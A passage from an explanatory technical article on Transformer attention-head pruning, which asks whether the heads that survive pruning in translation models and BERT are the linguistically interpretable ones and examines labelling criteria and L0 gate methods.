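# Whether the attention heads that survive pruning are the linguistically interpretable ones

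## The question, and the models it was asked about

The Transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its distinctive component is the attention head, which computes, for each word in a text, how much information to take from every other word. A model contains many heads working in parallel, and Vaswani's group noticed that different heads seemed to do different jobs, some apparently related to syntax.

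In 2019 researchers found that they could switch off, or prune, a large share of a trained model's attention heads and lose very little performance. Some heads are easy to interpret, such as one that looks at the previous word or one that links verbs to their subjects. Others show no pattern that anyone has managed to name. The dispute is over whether pruning tends to spare the interpretable heads.

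### How an attention head works

To process the sentence "The gardener planted roses in the garden", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. To update the vector for "planted", a head computes a query from "planted" and a key from every token in the sentence. It scores each key against the query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to these weights. If "gardener" gets a weight of 0.8 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the head passes mostly information about "gardener" to the position of "planted".

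A head that consistently attended from verbs to their subjects would have a syntactic role. But "gardener" is also the word just before "planted", so a positional head, one that nearly always attends most to the previous token, would produce the same weights here. Only sentences in which the subject and verb are not adjacent can distinguish the two kinds of head.

In symbols, for a query token $q$ and a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_n$, head $h$ computes

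$$\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x}, q) = W_o^h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^h \, W_v^h x_i, \qquad \alpha_i^h = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_q^h q)^\top (W_k^h x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The four matrices $W$ belong to that head alone and take their values from training. The number $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer adds up the outputs of its $N_h$ heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable $\xi_h$ in front of each one:

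$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(\mathbf{x}, q) = \sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \xi_h \, \mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x}, q), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

When every mask $\xi_h$ is 1, this is the ordinary model, and setting $\xi_h$ to 0 prunes head $h$. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) multiply each head's output in the same place by a gate $g_h$, which can take values between 0 and 1 during training.

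Pruning a head doesn't change the other heads in its layer, but it slightly changes the input to every later layer. Even a layer with no heads left still passes the token vectors on, because a residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. Multiplying a head's output by zero saves no computing time, but deleting heads can, which is one practical reason to prune. When Michel and colleagues deleted half the heads of one model, it ran up to 17.5 percent faster on large batches of text.

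Each layer also has a feed-forward block, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). It applies two learned matrices, with a simple non-linear function between them, to each token's vector separately, so information moves between tokens only through the attention heads. That is why people looking for grammatical relations inside a Transformer, such as the link between a verb and its subject, tend to start with the heads.

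### A translation model and a pre-trained model

Nearly all the evidence comes from two kinds of model. By coincidence both have 144 heads.

The translation Transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Each has six layers, with eight heads per layer for each kind of attention. The encoder has 48 self-attention heads, which pass information between source tokens. The decoder has 48 self-attention heads, which can attend only to the part of the translation already written, and 48 decoder-to-encoder heads, which attend to the source. Voita and colleagues trained models of this design to translate from English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs for each language. They trained another English–Russian model on six million pairs of film and television subtitles. The weights started out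 random, so the heads learned their functions entirely from training on translation. Voita and colleagues assigned roles only to encoder heads.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a different sort of model, built at Google, which has an encoder and no decoder. The version in the pruning studies, BERT-base, has 12 layers of 12 heads and 110 million parameters. In pre-training, the model learned to fill in hidden words in books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, with 15 percent of the tokens selected for prediction. It also learned to judge whether one passage really followed another. In fine-tuning, which follows, researchers add a small output layer for a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, and train all the weights further on labelled examples, usually for a few passes through the data.

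A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. When researchers fine-tune BERT, the seed typically determines the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples, but the pre-trained weights are the same every time. Head 5 of layer 3 therefore starts as the same head in every run, and researchers can ask whether it survives pruning in all of them. Translation models trained from scratch do not allow this comparison. A new seed produces new heads, so heads in the same position in two models have little reason to be alike, although heads with the same role can appear in both.

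The other difference between the two models, which may matter more, is the task used to judge their heads. Voita and colleagues pruned heads while measuring performance on the task the model was trained for. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, but researchers judged the importance of its heads on a different task. A head that links verbs to their objects could help predict a missing noun without helping to sort film reviews. If so, opposite results from the two models would not necessarily conflict.

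### What the scores measure

Translation studies report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a model's output shares with a human reference translation. The best English–German system of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. It estimated that when two systems differed by 0.27 BLEU, the metric matched human judgement about which was better no more often than chance. At a difference of 1.06 points, it matched 65 percent of the time. BLEU is more reliable when one system is a modified version of the other, as a pruned model is of its parent. A two-point difference between such systems matched human judgement about 90 percent of the time, against roughly 55 percent for unrelated systems. If a pruned model scores within a few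 tenths of a point of the original, BLEU can't reliably detect whether it translates worse. It may, for instance, have become worse at handling a rare construction.

BERT studies mostly use GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled from existing datasets.

| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 |
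| SST-2 | Is this film review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 |
| QQP | Do these two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 |
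| RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Is the sentence still true with this noun in place of the pronoun? | 634 |

If heads with grammatical roles matter for any GLUE task, they should matter for CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected its 10,657 sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, where authors mark their own examples as acceptable or not. For example, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable, but "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. The two sentences use nearly the same words, so a model that ignores how the words fit together has little basis for telling them apart.

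About 70 percent of the CoLA sentences are acceptable, so a model that always answered "acceptable" would be right 70 percent of the time. To avoid rewarding this, researchers score the task with the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives 0 for uninformed guessing. Five linguistics doctoral students who judged 200 of the sentences had an average correlation of 0.70 with the published labels, and BERT-base scored 0.52 on the test set. Most of the other tasks use plain accuracy, and BERT-base's scores on them are much higher, such as 93.5 percent on the film reviews in SST-2. A ten-point drop on CoLA is therefore not comparable to a ten-point drop on SST-2, and an average over all nine tasks mixes the two measures.

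### Two findings that do not fit together

The BERT side of the dispute took its framing from image recognition. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone from the same initial weights. They called these subnetworks winning tickets because their initial weights happened to suit training. The same subnetworks did far worse when they were given new random weights.

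*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) applied the idea to BERT. Here the weights are reset to their pre-trained values, and a ticket is a subnetwork, the part of the model that a set of masks leaves active. The pre-trained weights already hold whatever the model learned from billions of words, so a subnetwork may train well on its own because it contains the right components or because almost any components would have worked.

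The two results, in brief:

- In translation models, Voita and colleagues found that the encoder heads which lasted longest under pruning were largely ones with recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a particular grammatical relation.
- In BERT, Prasanna and colleagues found that the surviving heads changed from seed to seed and were no more likely than heads in general to show patterns that could carry linguistic information. Subnetworks of randomly chosen components often did almost as well after retraining.

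Part of the apparent conflict comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the surviving heads have interpretable roles. The second is whether heads with interpretable roles survive more often than heads without them. The third is whether heads with interpretable roles survive because of those roles.

Suppose a model has 48 heads, pruning leaves ten, and eight of those ten have a role that someone can name. The descriptive answer is yes, because most of the survivors are interpretable. To tell whether interpretable heads were more likely to survive, we also have to inspect the 38 that were pruned. If 30 of them had nameable roles, the proportion was about four in five in both groups, so interpretable heads were no more likely to survive than the others. If only five did, interpretable heads were much more likely to survive.

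Even a strong association between interpretability and survival would not show why the heads survive. Interpretable heads might survive because their outputs are large, or because they are in layers that the method prunes less. To find the cause, one could intervene on the role itself, either by removing the heads that have a given role and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads, or by replacing a head with a fixed rule that reproduces its attention pattern.

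Voita and colleagues observed that heads with positional and syntactic functions were pruned last, and concluded that those functions were the most important for translation. This conclusion is causal, but the order of pruning mainly supports an association. Prasanna and colleagues tested the association directly by comparing the surviving heads with all of BERT's heads, though they used a much coarser method to decide which heads might be linguistic. Their answer was negative, but many individual survivors could still have clear roles.

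### Why the answer matters

If the heads that survive pruning were the ones with readable functions, pruning would be evidence about how a model works. The survivors would be a short list of the parts worth studying, and their roles would partly explain what the model does. Prasanna and colleagues began with the hope that the properties of good subnetworks might show what knowledge BERT uses. But if survival depends on the random seed and the pruning procedure, the survivors are just one of many sets of heads that could have performed the task. Pruning would still make models smaller and faster, but it would explain much less about how they work.

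Researchers still rely on the inference. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pruned small models at OpenAI to the fewest components that could still perform one simple task, such as closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. They then interpreted the remaining components as the model's mechanism. They also checked that the task failed when they disabled those components and left the rest of the model running, because they did not take survival as sufficient proof. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) compared pruning heads to replacing them with short, readable programs.

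In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted gates to the attention heads of Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They found several largely different sets of heads that were each enough for the same task. They also observed that earlier work on pruning heads had concentrated on small, specially trained Transformers and on BERT, with little on current large models.

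## How a head gets a linguistic label

Researchers use different criteria for calling a head interpretable, so the same head can pass one published test for syntax and fail another. Whether the surviving heads are interpretable therefore depends partly on the criterion.

Most of the tests start from attention weights. For one head and one input, the weights form a grid called the attention map, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it can attend to. The map shows where a head gets its information, but not what the head passes on or whether later layers use it.

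### Beating a rule based on position

Voita and colleagues found their roles by looking at attention maps from the translation encoder, and they looked hardest at the heads that seemed to matter most. To rank the heads they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the word the model is about to output and traces it back through the layers, dividing the credit among the heads. They settled on three roles:

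- A positional head puts its largest weight on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice this was always the previous or the next token.
- A syntactic head finds a grammatically related word more often than a rule based on position would.
- A rare-word head points to the least frequent words in the sentence.

The syntactic test covers four relations: a verb's subject, a verb's object, an adjective modifying a noun, and an adverb modifying a verb. Voita's group ran an automatic parser over English sentences that the models had not seen in training. For each head, they calculated how often the largest attention weight from a verb fell on that verb's object, ignoring the end-of-sentence token. This percentage is the head's accuracy for verb → object. They measured both directions of every relation separately. They compared each accuracy with that of a rule that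 always picks the related word's most common relative position. A head is syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10 percent higher than the rule's.

The rule is meant to screen out positional heads, which find a related word whenever it is adjacent, as "gardener" is to "planted". In the data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition, the subject comes just before the verb, its most common position, 35 percent of the time. A head that always attended to the previous word would be right only as often as the rule, so it would fail the test.

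The table gives the accuracy of the best of the 48 encoder heads for each relation, in percent, for the two English–Russian models.

| Attention from → to | WMT: best head | WMT: position rule | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| subject → verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| verb → object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| object → verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
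| noun → adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| adjective → noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| verb → adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| adverb → verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

Only the subject and object relations clearly pass. On WMT, the best head found a verb's object 78 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the rule, but for noun → adjective the margin was two points. Verb → subject and adjective → noun are exactly at the threshold on WMT, with margins of ten points, and the margin for adjective → noun shrinks to one point on subtitles. Voita and colleagues don't state whether their 10 percent means percentage points or a proportion of the rule's score. If it is a proportion, adverb → verb passes too, since 52 is 13 percent more than 46. The number of heads counted as syntactic therefore depends on which meaning is used.

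The best verb → subject head was much more accurate on subtitles than on WMT. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because a Russian verb has to agree with its subject, and about 53 percent of the subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, against 9 percent in WMT. Voita and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a model develops a syntactic head when one helps with its training task, so it would be risky to generalise from one task to another.

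The researchers identified the rare-word role differently. In every translation model, relevance propagation ranked one head in the first layer far above its neighbours, and they found that this head pointed to rare words. Among subtitle sentences with a word outside the 500 most common, it pointed to the rarest word in 66 percent and to one of the two rarest in 83 percent. On WMT, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than half of such sentences. The researchers used no threshold or baseline for this role. A head that simply attended to nouns might also do well, since the rarest word in a sentence is often a noun.

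In this case, researchers identified the important heads before labeling them. This makes it harder to tell whether importance and interpretability go together, because people who study the important heads most closely are more likely to find labels for them. A role that existed only among unimportant heads might never have been named. The syntactic test is less open to this objection, since Voita's group ran it on every encoder head.

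Two other groups used much the same test on BERT. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested BERT-base on newspaper text. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, tested BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and added a second control, a BERT-large with random weights.

| Relation | BERT-base: best head | BERT-base: position rule | BERT-large: best head | BERT-large: position rule | Random weights: best head |
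|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

In both versions of BERT, the best head beat the rule by more than ten points on subjects and objects and by less than ten on adjectives and adverbs, much as in the translation models. The last column gives results for the random network, to test whether the best of 384 heads could score well by luck. The best head there found 13 percent of objects, so luck can't account for a score of 86 percent.

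Htut and colleagues also repeated the test on BERT-large after fine-tuning it on CoLA and on MNLI, and the scores for these four relations moved by less than four points. This matters for the pruning studies because it suggests that a head with a syntactic role in pre-trained BERT usually keeps it after fine-tuning. Neither group found a head that handled grammar in general. Clark and colleagues' best single head got 34.5 percent of all relations right, compared with 26.3 percent for always picking the next word.

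### The shape of the attention map

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) used a coarser method that needs no parser, sorting BERT's attention maps into five classes by their appearance.

| Shape | What the head is doing |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | Each token attends to the one before or after it |
| Vertical | Nearly all tokens attend to the same few, mainly the special tokens that open the input and separate its parts |
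| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of these two |
| Block | Tokens attend within their own sentence, when the input contains two |
| Heterogeneous | Anything else |

The researchers classified about 400 attention maps by hand and trained a small image-recognition network on them. The network reached an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. They ran it on maps from BERT models fine-tuned on seven GLUE tasks. The share of maps it classified as heterogeneous ranged from 32 percent on MRPC to 61 percent on QQP.

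Kovaleva and colleagues treat this share as an upper bound on the heads that could carry linguistic information. A head that follows grammar should produce an irregular map, because subjects and objects appear in different places in different sentences. But a head with no consistent behaviour would too, and the classifier never compares a map with the grammar of the sentence, so the true share could be anywhere between zero and the bound.

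The scheme also treats previous-token and next-token heads differently. Voita's group count them as interpretable, whereas Kovaleva's group attribute them to BERT's pre-training and do not count them as linguistic. A surviving head that always attends to the previous word is therefore evidence for interpretable survivors under Voita's definition, but evidence against linguistic survivors under Kovaleva's. Prasanna and colleagues used these map shapes to judge BERT's survivors, so some of their disagreement with Voita's group is about definitions.

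The upper bound may also be too low. When Kovaleva's group looked for heads linking verbs to their subjects, the candidates had diagonal attention maps, because an English subject is so often next to its verb. Such a head would not count as heterogeneous even if it did track the link between subject and verb.

The separator token creates a similar problem. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, it receives more than half of all attention. Clark and colleagues found that, from layer 5 onwards, changing those weights would have very little effect on the model's loss. They suspect that attention to the separator is a "no-op" for a head when its function doesn't apply. In the head that is best at identifying objects, objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Most rows of this head's attention map would therefore form a vertical stripe, and an image classifier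 could easily label the head as vertical even though it is one of the most accurate syntactic heads in BERT. The position-based tests avoid this problem because they exclude special tokens when finding the largest weight.

### Scoring attention against an even spread

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) objected that existing tests used a different method and an arbitrary threshold for each role, and relied on averages without checking how much a head's behaviour varied between inputs. They proposed a single score for all roles. For each token, they list the tokens that a head with a given role should attend to, and call this set a sieve. The sieve for the subject role is the verb's subject. For the local role, it is the five tokens from two before the current one to two after it. The sieve for the delimiter role is the special tokens, and the sieve for the block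 role is the tokens in the same sentence.

The sieve bias score compares the average weight on the sieve with the average weight on the whole input. For head $h$, role $f$, current token $t$ and input $I$, with sieve $S$:

$$\beta_h^f(t, I) = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_h(t, s)}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t' \in I} \alpha_h(t, t')}$$

Here $\alpha_h(t, s)$ is the weight that the head gives to token $s$ from token $t$, and $|S|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of tokens in the sieve and the input. Since all the weights from one token add up to one, the formula reduces to

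$$\beta = A \cdot \frac{|I|}{|S|}$$

where $A$ is the total attention on the sieve. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. Suppose the input has 20 tokens and a head gives 0.3 of the attention from a verb to its subject. An average token gets 0.05, so the score is 6.

Pande and colleagues set the threshold at 3, the next whole number above the mean score for all heads and roles, which was about 2.8. They then scored each head on 1,000 inputs per task. A head gets a role if a one-tailed test rejects, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that its mean score is 3 or less. They ran the test separately for each role, so one head can have several.

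The threshold is easier to reach in longer inputs. To score 3 on a single subject token, a head must put 15 percent of its attention there in a 20-token input, but only 7.5 percent in a 40-token input and 2.3 percent in a 128-token input. In a 40-token input, a head could reach the threshold for a subject head with 7.5 percent of its attention on the subject and 60 percent on the separator. Voita's test would require the subject to get the largest weight.

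The score also does not correct for position. If the subject comes just before the verb 35 percent of the time, as in the WMT data, a head that puts all its attention on the previous token scores 20 in those cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 7 in 20-token inputs. That is easily enough to label it a subject head, although the same head fails Voita's test. It is also labeled a local head, with a score of 4 on the five-token sieve.

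The significance test is less strict than it looks because it tests only the mean. A head that scores 1 on 800 inputs and 15 on the other 200 has a mean of 3.8, far enough above 3 to pass comfortably, yet its attention shows no preference for the sieve on 80% of inputs. Pande's group were worried about this kind of lopsided distribution, and testing the mean solves only part of the problem.

They applied the method to a BERT-base model that they had pre-trained themselves and then fine-tuned on four GLUE tasks. On average:

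- 73.4 percent of heads were delimiter heads.
- 70.9 percent of the syntactic heads were also local heads, though this ranged from 42.1 to 88.8 percent depending on the task.
- Only 9.4 percent of heads had no role at all.

The local and syntactic scores were closely correlated, with Spearman coefficients between 0.73 and 0.85 (1 means the two rankings are identical). When the researchers split the roles more finely, one head in a model fine-tuned on QNLI had eight of the nine roles. Pande and colleagues explain that many grammatically related words are near each other, so a head that attends to neighbouring words also attends to related ones. That seems right, but it also means that many of their syntactic heads may only be attending to neighbouring words.

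### Labels and what heads do

Even a strict label describes only where a head attends. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, checked whether heads that pass Voita's test perform the function their label implies. They used GPT-2 small, a next-word prediction model in which earlier research had found four heads that attend from verbs to subjects.

Timkey and Linzen's 48 sentences each contained a distracting noun, as in "The flower by the bed is". A flower might be blooming and a bed might be made, so the model's predictions for the next word show which noun it treats as the subject. They scored these predictions from 0, where the model behaves as if "bed" were the only noun, to 1, where it behaves as if "flower" were. GPT-2 averaged 0.94. They then forced the four heads to attend only to the distracting noun when processing the verb. If GPT-2 relied on these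 heads to find the subject, the score should have dropped below 0.5, but it only fell to 0.72.

Timkey and Linzen also intervened in the same way on random sets of four other heads. In 12.3 percent of their simulations, a random set had more effect than the subject heads, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5 percent standard. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, a random set had more effect in 3.5 percent. They tested only one small model on one kind of sentence, so the result doesn't show that syntactic heads are generally unused. The other heads may hold the same information, or the four heads may have mattered more earlier in training.

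Kovaleva and colleagues had a similar result in BERT. They looked for heads that connect a word such as "sell" with the participants in the event, such as the buyer and the goods. To exclude heads that just link neighboring words, they used 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart. Two of the 144 heads had average weights above the 99th percentile for all heads. That isn't strong evidence by itself, since one or two heads out of 144 will always be above the 99th percentile. When the researchers replaced either head's attention with equal weights for every token, accuracy did not drop on any of the GLUE tasks they tried.

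Labels can be better when they describe what a head writes into the token vectors. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) labeled heads without attention maps, using the matrices that produce a head's output. For any token in the vocabulary, these matrices show which other tokens the head would make more likely if it attended to that token. A head gets the label "country to capital" if it promotes "Paris" when it attends to "France" and does the same for enough other countries. In most of the models, the right capital had to be among the ten tokens the head promoted most for at least 15 percent of the country-capital pairs.

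They then tested the labels by removing heads. In one model, removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97 percent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95 percent. Accuracy on other tasks was unaffected. The results were less clear for some other labels. Without its copying heads, the model still answered 68 percent of the copying questions correctly. The labels mostly describe relations between word meanings or word forms, and none covers finding the subject of a sentence, so these tests can't show what Voita's syntactic heads do.

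### How many heads would get a label anyway

Pande's figures complicate any claim about survivors. If 90.6 percent of heads have a role, ten heads picked at random will include about nine with a role on average, and at least eight about 94 percent of the time. Eight interpretable survivors out of ten would then be slightly fewer than expected by chance. Under a narrower definition, fewer heads would qualify by chance. Clark and colleagues found that nine of BERT-base's 144 heads put more than half of their attention on the previous or the next token. Ten heads picked at random would include fewer than one of these on average, so even three or four among ten survivors would be surprising.

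Newer methods also label a large share of all heads. Elhelo and Geva had GPT-4o describe what each head does, and it found a describable operation in 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For their tests of particular relations, they set the 15 percent threshold by comparison with randomly initialized heads, as Htut's group had done with BERT. That control guards against seeing patterns in noise, but it doesn't replace a comparison with the pruned heads, which are also trained.

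Much of Pande's high figure comes from delimiter heads, and it isn't obvious that these should count. It is easy to see what they attend to, but if heads attend to the separator by default when their function doesn't apply, many heads with this label may be inactive on most tokens. Nearly all of BERT's heads are interpretable if delimiter heads count, but the same attention maps give a lower base rate without them.

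Research on models that process images as well as text shows how much such choices can matter. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads by how much they attended to the part of an image that a question was about. When they split their data in half at random, the two halves shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. But when they changed which tokens' attention they measured, for example from the last token of the prompt to the words of the question, typically only 49 of the 100 stayed the same.

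Kadir and Sonntag also found that a single random comparison can be badly misleading. They tested whether redirecting a set of heads to a different part of the image would change the model's answer. None of their twelve selected sets scored above 0.18, while individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a selected set could have looked excellent or useless depending on which random set it was compared with. They therefore used many random sets, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. The equivalent for pruning is to label every head in the model using one fixed definition, then compare the share of labelled heads among the survivors with the share in many random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers.

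## Pruning with learned gates in translation models

Voita and colleagues judged the importance of encoder heads in their translation models in two ways. First they estimated how much each head contributed to a trained model's output. Then they trained the model further with a penalty that switched off most of its heads, and looked for roles among the remaining heads.

### Relevance and confidence

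The estimates come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of each output word back through the model. It divides the score among the neurons of the last layer, where a neuron is one number in a vector. It then divides each share among the neurons of the layer before, and so on back to the encoder, keeping the total constant. When a neuron $v$ is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, each earlier neuron $u$ receives this fraction of $v$'s relevance:

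$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

Here $W_{u,v}$ is the weight of the connection from $u$ to $v$. If one neuron adds 6 to the sum and another adds 2, the first gets three quarters of the relevance. The calculation ignores the network's non-linear activation functions, so the result is an approximation.

Voita's group calculated a head's relevance by adding up the relevance of the neurons in its output and dividing by the total for all heads in the same layer. They averaged this share over every word the model generated for a set of development sentences. If eight heads in a layer contributed equally, each would score 0.125. A few heads in each layer scored far above the rest.

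Because of the division by layer, scores can't be compared across layers. Every layer has a top head, even if nearly all the relevance bypasses that layer's heads through the residual connection. The score also measures influence on the word the model predicts, whether or not that word is correct, so a head could rank highly by contributing to mistakes.

The second measure, confidence, is the average of a head's largest attention weight, ignoring the end-of-sentence token. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on one word each time has a confidence of 0.9, while one that spreads its attention evenly over 20 words has a confidence of 0.05.

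Relevance and confidence were mostly high for the same heads, and many of these heads had labels. Every positional head had a confidence above 0.8 in all three language pairs, and positional heads were also among the most relevant. The clear exception was the rare-word head, which had the highest relevance in the first layer but low confidence. Voita and colleagues show these comparisons in charts and say that the two measures agree "to a reasonable extent", but they don't report a correlation.

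The overlap makes it hard to tell why the labelled heads matter. A confident head passes on information mostly from a single word, while a head with low confidence averages over many words, which may cancel out much of the detail. Confident heads could have more influence for that reason alone, whether or not they follow a pattern anyone could name. Comparing labelled and unlabelled heads with similar confidence would help separate the two explanations, but Voita and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

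### Making the number of heads trainable

The labelled heads have high relevance, but the others could still do something useful that nobody has described. Voita's group built their pruning method to test this. The gate on each head's output, $g_i$, has the same setting for every sentence, so a head that is vital in a few unusual sentences but unneeded in the rest survives only if it is worth keeping on average.

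Ideally, training would minimise the translation loss plus a charge for each open gate. The number of open gates is the $L_0$ norm:

$$L_0(g_1, \dots, g_h) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \left(1 - [\![\, g_i = 0 \,]\!]\right)$$

The double bracket equals 1 if the gate is exactly zero and 0 otherwise. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in each parameter. Moving a gate from 0.8 to 0.7 doesn't change the count of nonzero gates. The count falls only when a gate reaches zero, so its gradient never pushes a gate towards zero. Trying every combination is also impractical, since 48 heads have about 281 trillion possible subsets.

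A penalty on gate size would have a usable gradient, but it would shrink every gate, including those of useful heads. The model could also offset a smaller gate with larger weights elsewhere in the same head. The $L_0$ penalty is the same for every open gate, whatever its size.

Voita's group took their solution from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which had used it to remove neurons from image classifiers. The technique makes each gate random during training and penalises the probability that the gate is open. Unlike the number of open gates, this probability changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied the same technique to individual weights.

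The gate values come from a distribution called the Hard Concrete. To draw a value $z$, the program picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\log\alpha$, which determines how likely the gate is to be open. The other three numbers are fixed. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the values of $s$ cluster near 0 and 1. The limits $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ stretch the range of $s$ so that it runs from just below 0 to just above 1. The last step sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Without the stretching, a gate could never reach 0, so the head would never be completely off.

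The probability that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Louizos and colleagues used $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 2/3$. For a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 1/28$, or about 0.036. Stretching turns this into −0.057, so the gate is closed. A draw of 0.5 gives a half-open gate, and a draw of 0.9 gives a fully open one. The formula gives a probability of 0.83 that this gate is at least partly open. Lowering $\log\alpha$ to −3 reduces the probability to 0.20, as the table shows.

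| $\log\alpha$ | Closed ($z = 0$) | Partly open | Fully open ($z = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Voita and colleagues gave each head its own distribution and trained the model on the objective

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{xent}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{h} \left(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the Transformer's weights and $\phi$ for the parameters of the gates. $L_{\text{xent}}$ is the usual translation loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the reference translation. The program drew new gate values for each batch of about 16,000 source tokens.

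A gate that is always open adds the penalty weight $\lambda$ to the objective, and a gate that is always closed adds nothing. Roughly, a head survives if closing it would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$ after the rest of the encoder has adjusted, so fewer heads survive when $\lambda$ is larger.

A head's survival therefore depends on the other heads. Suppose two heads both link verbs to their objects, and the model translates almost as well with either one alone but clearly worse with neither. The penalty favours closing one of them even though they have the same role, and small differences or chance may decide which.

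Voita and colleagues found that by the end of training almost every gate was either nearly always closed or nearly always fully open. The penalty discourages open gates but doesn't favour 1 over 0.5, so they attribute the lack of middle values to the noise in the gates. After training they fixed each gate at 0 or 1, whichever was more probable, which left an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads.

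### Starting from a finished model and freezing the decoder

Voita's group trained the full translation model to convergence, then added the gates and continued training with the penalty. In preliminary experiments, this scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than either using the penalty from the start or training a model with the smaller number of heads from scratch.

Further training is important because the other weights have adapted to every head's output. *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* (2019), a blog post about the experiment, points out that even if a head produced only noise, the rest of the network would be tuned to that noise. Training the weights and gates together lets the encoder adjust gradually as gates close, but it also changes the surviving heads somewhat.

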